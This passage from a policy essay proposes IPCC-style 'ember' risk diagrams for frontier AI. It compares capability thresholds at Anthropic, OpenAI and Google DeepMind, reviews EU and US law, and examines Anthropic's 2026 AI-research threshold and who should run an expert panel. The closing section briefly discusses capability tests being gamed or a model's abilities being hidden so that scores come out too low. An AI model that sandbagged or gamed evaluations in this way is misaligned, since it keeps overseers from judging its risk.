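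The report did take a position on 2 °C, however. It proposed treating the limit as a "defence line", an upper limit that governments should defend while aiming for less warming. It called the common view of the limit as a "guardrail", with safety on one side and danger on the other, inadequate. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the dialogue's last message was that the science on a 1.5 °C limit was "less robust" but that governments should still push the line as low as possible. That advice goes beyond the colours because it relies on a reasonable value judgement, that people should be cautious when the evidence is thin.

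What governments did with the conclusions depended on politics. In *Remember the Science* (2015), Climate Action Network complains that in June 2015 Saudi Arabia and others sidelined an agreement to pass them to the negotiators preparing for Paris. The network campaigned for a lower limit, so this is one side's account. In December, governments adopted the goal of holding warming "well below 2 °C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. *Framing and Context*, the opening chapter of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C, describes the dialogue as the main part of the review that ended in Paris.

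No column changes colour at "well below 2 °C". Governments had chosen the 2 °C limit before the dialogue began, and small island states had been demanding 1.5 °C for years. Governments adopted 1.5 °C as an aim before they asked the IPCC to report on it. The embers probably mattered most by making it hard to keep calling 2 °C safe, though nobody can measure how much they contributed.

### What triggers a decision about AI now

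AI companies mostly act on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger a precaution. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), with the wording slightly simplified.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training; a second threshold for novel weapons | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts make new ones | Enough help to attackers with modest resources to add expected harm on a severe scale |
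| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles in pace | High: like giving every researcher a skilled mid-career assistant. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Progress substantially faster than in the past, or full automation of a research team |
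| What follows | Planned safeguards and a public account of the risk | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | A review of the safety case before release, and tighter security |

The thresholds are hard to compare. A company whose pace of progress had tripled would be past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's figure for Critical. Google DeepMind uses the word "substantially" and gives no number. It also includes expected harm in its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, so a capability test alone can't show that a model has crossed one. Anthropic also has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and Google DeepMind has one for manipulation.

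OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 Astra became the company's first model to reach Critical, its highest level for cyberattacks, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The threshold changed what the company did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. But OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, as Astra approached the threshold. By the end of September, it wanted structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run could continue, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The new rules may well be stricter, but outsiders still have reason to worry when a company can change a threshold that its own model is about to reach.

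Anthropic has changed its rules too. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy specified the safeguards needed at each capability level to keep risk acceptable. The company had promised to pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay development if it had a clear lead and no strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July.

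The argument for the change is worth taking seriously. If one careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. But if every company reasons this way, none of them stops. Anthropic accepts this and writes that third parties would probably be the best judges of whether a developer's safety argument is adequate.

### What the law asks companies to estimate

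The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most demanding. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 3.3, they should model each systemic risk with at least state-of-the-art methods, by working out how a model could lead to harm in scenarios they have already described. Under Measure 3.4, they should then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a score, a grid or a probability distribution, in numbers or in words, so an ember would qualify. The company then compares its estimate with its own criteria for acceptable risk, which are usually tiers of capability.

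California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers have to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage, but doesn't require developers to estimate how probable one is. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

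None of the three fixes a probability of disaster at which a company has to stop.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of expected harm that triggers a precaution or that nobody may exceed, such as a 1 in 50 chance each year of 1,000 extra deaths.

Capability thresholds have practical advantages. Testers can check them before release, other testers can repeat the check, and engineers know what they are looking for. Estimates of harm are much less precise. In the ransomware study, human and simulated experts sometimes differed more than tenfold on the total. A company that wanted to release a model could also get under a limit on estimated harm by lowering two or three factors that nobody can verify.

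Test scores alone can't justify where a capability threshold is set. Putting the line for cyberattacks at one task rather than the next depends on a view about harm, which people can't dispute unless someone writes it down. The threshold also stays in the same place when hospitals improve their defences or let them decay. A government choosing between spending on hospital security and on flood walls needs to measure both dangers in the same units, which a capability threshold doesn't allow.

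The two kinds of threshold work better together, and an ember can connect them. The government decides how much harm is too much, the experts judge the capability at which AI would cause it, and testers watch for that capability. The invented hospital panel put the transition to high risk between 8 and 64 hours of skilled human work. A cautious government would use the lower end. It would also need time to act, so it should set the trigger earlier still:

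trigger = start of transition / 2^(time needed to act / doubling time)

If hospitals need 7.2 months to install better defences and task lengths double every 3.6 months, task lengths will double twice during the installation, so the trigger is 8 / 2² = 2 hours. If the doubling time fell to 2.4 months, the trigger would fall to 1 hour, even though the ember had not changed. At the recent pace, models would have passed the 2-hour mark about 16 months before reaching today's 40 hours. A minister who waited for a model to enter the red would start more than a year late.

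### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

Much can depend on a single threshold, as a recent case shows. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely to follow. Doubling means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, if computing and algorithms together normally improve models ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would improve them 81-fold (9²).

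In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

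METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought the public wording, "less than 2", understated it. In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 means a 76-fold improvement, and 2 means 81-fold. The uncertainty is far larger than that difference. METR's later estimate for October ranged from 1.3 to 3, or 17-fold to 729-fold. If a 90% range of that width applied in July, the chance that the true figure was above 2 was about 48%. The public wording was fair as a summary of the central estimate, but it poorly reflected what the company knew.

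Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings for investors then changed twice in about two weeks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares them:

| Date | What the filing told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
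| 10 November | The company had met the threshold, judging by expected models and its overall rate of progress |

The day before the last filing, the company had stated in the document for its newest released model that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. This is compatible with the filing, because the document concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had earlier written in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the line already appeared to have been crossed. However, according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed" for July.

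Suppose an outside panel had published an ember in early 2026, with the pace of AI progress as its scale and a transition to high risk from 1.5 to 3 times the old pace. Readings of 1.97 and 2.03 would have been the same orange. The company would have had little to gain from choosing one side of the line, and the public and private reports could have used the same colour. The panel would also have had to judge how much harm a doubled pace is likely to do. Anthropic's threshold doesn't measure that harm, so METR could find both that the models may have crossed it and that the risk from them was low.

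The panel would have made less difference to the evidence. METR had unusual access but needed Anthropic's permission to publish what it saw, and Anthropic defended its heavy redactions by saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. A panel would have needed the same permission. The November decision rested on forecasts of future models, and the filing doesn't state how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when. Outsiders can't check a colour based on such forecasts any better than the sentence in the filing.

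A panel would also have had no power over what came next. Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to its own plans, such as logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for threats, but does not commit it to a pause. It also may not guarantee a full outside review. The policy requires one when a risk report covers a model past the threshold and is heavily redacted, and the company says its newest released model is not past the threshold.

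### Who should run the panel

Governments already get reviews of the evidence on AI from two international assessments, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's newer Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first findings in July 2026.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers named by about 30 countries and international bodies | 40 experts from all five UN regions, serving in a personal capacity |
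| Mandate | Began with the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park; covers what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them | From the UN General Assembly in 2025; covers opportunities, risks and impacts in seven domains, from the economy to human rights |
| Independence | The writers control the content; Britain's AISI provides the secretariat | The General Assembly appoints the members; governments do not instruct them |
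| Timing | Second report in February 2026 | Next annual report due for a meeting of governments in May 2027 |
| Risk levels or confidence ratings | No common scale of either kind | None in the panel's outline of its findings |

Neither body rates risks as an ember panel would. The outline of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities, but it doesn't rate how bad that is for hospitals or elections. The two bodies also overlap, so matching ratings from them would be weaker confirmation than they appeared. Bengio sits on the UN panel and, with the journalist Maria Ressa, signed the message that accompanied its report.

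The UN panel has the better claim to legitimacy, since countries that build no advanced AI will bear much of the harm and had a say in its membership. It also faces more political pressure. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are, cast one of the two votes against. If the American government rejects an ember in advance, the panel will have trouble getting evidence for it from American companies. The International AI Safety Report is smaller and more technical, but its secretariat belongs to one government's AI institute.

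The IPCC's experience in 2007 shows the risk of giving governments the final say on a diagram. Governments should agree on the definitions of the levels before anyone knows the colours, and should have no vote on the colours themselves. They could still ignore the colours, as the Paris negotiators could have ignored the dialogue, but they should not be able to drop a column from a report in a closing session.

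Commercial pressure is harder to see. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. In its May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected to the way the company had used a staff survey. So the veto doesn't seem to have stopped METR from criticising the company. But readers can't see a review that a company has vetoed, and an evaluator that will need access again has a reason to be polite.

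Anthropic's policy has sensible rules for a full outside review. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and shouldn't depend entirely on such companies for its income. Reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold by law or to protect its legal rights, and they can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. But these rules bind the company only in certain cases. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested such a review of the August report but had not. A panel with a legal right to the evidence wouldn't have to wait for a request.

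The November decision appeared in a securities filing, which may be significant. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies face penalties for misleading investors, and are less likely to face them for misleading statements in a risk report written under a voluntary policy. A duty to give an ember panel accurate evidence would need penalties similar to those for misleading investors.

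Dividing the work is probably the most workable arrangement. The UN panel could appoint the experts and publish the ember, using definitions that governments had agreed on. National institutes and evaluators such as METR, which already handle confidential results, could examine the secret evidence and report to the experts. The main drawback is that annual reports would lag behind AI progress, because at the recent pace the length of tasks AI can complete doubles three times between reports. The panel also plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, which could include a new line for today's models or a revised column. If American companies refused to cooperate, the International AI Safety Report would be a better place to publish the ember, though it would have less legitimacy.

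### False comfort and moving targets

Some people will object that coloured levels could themselves do harm. Readers can take a yellow column as permission, as people did with the 2 °C limit. A hospital manager who sees yellow may cancel the security upgrade that the experts had assumed when they rated the risk.

Verbal ratings already carry this danger. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that two of the company's four ratings had worsened but none was above "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low" even though the company's best tests had become too easy to be informative. The rating for known chemical and biological weapons worsened after the company discovered an eleven-month-old gap in one of its filters, so readers of the earlier rating had been relying on a faulty safeguard.

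An ember reduces this problem if it clearly states the conditions it assumes. A confidence level beside the transition would have shown that the evidence for "low" had weakened, and a second column without the filter would have shown how much the rating depended on the filter. Many readers will look only at the colour, whatever the caption says, but an ember should be compared with what they have now, which is the word "low" on a scale that the company chose.

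The other half of the objection is that levels become targets. If regulators act when a model reaches 16 hours, a developer has a reason to train one that scores 15, or to choose a test that gives that score. Governments could also treat the start of the red as an allowance and relax controls on models below it. Capability thresholds already have this fault, and the argument over 1.97 shows how a sharp line affects a company's choice of words.

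Testers can keep their tasks secret and use several kinds, so that developers can't tune a model to one of them. Regulators can attach small duties to the start of a transition and heavier ones further up, so that developers gain less by stopping just short of any point. Regulators can also act on the estimated deaths behind the colour, since 95 and 105 deaths a year call for nearly the same response. A developer could still hide what its model can do, in which case the test scores would be too low and the ember would show too little risk.
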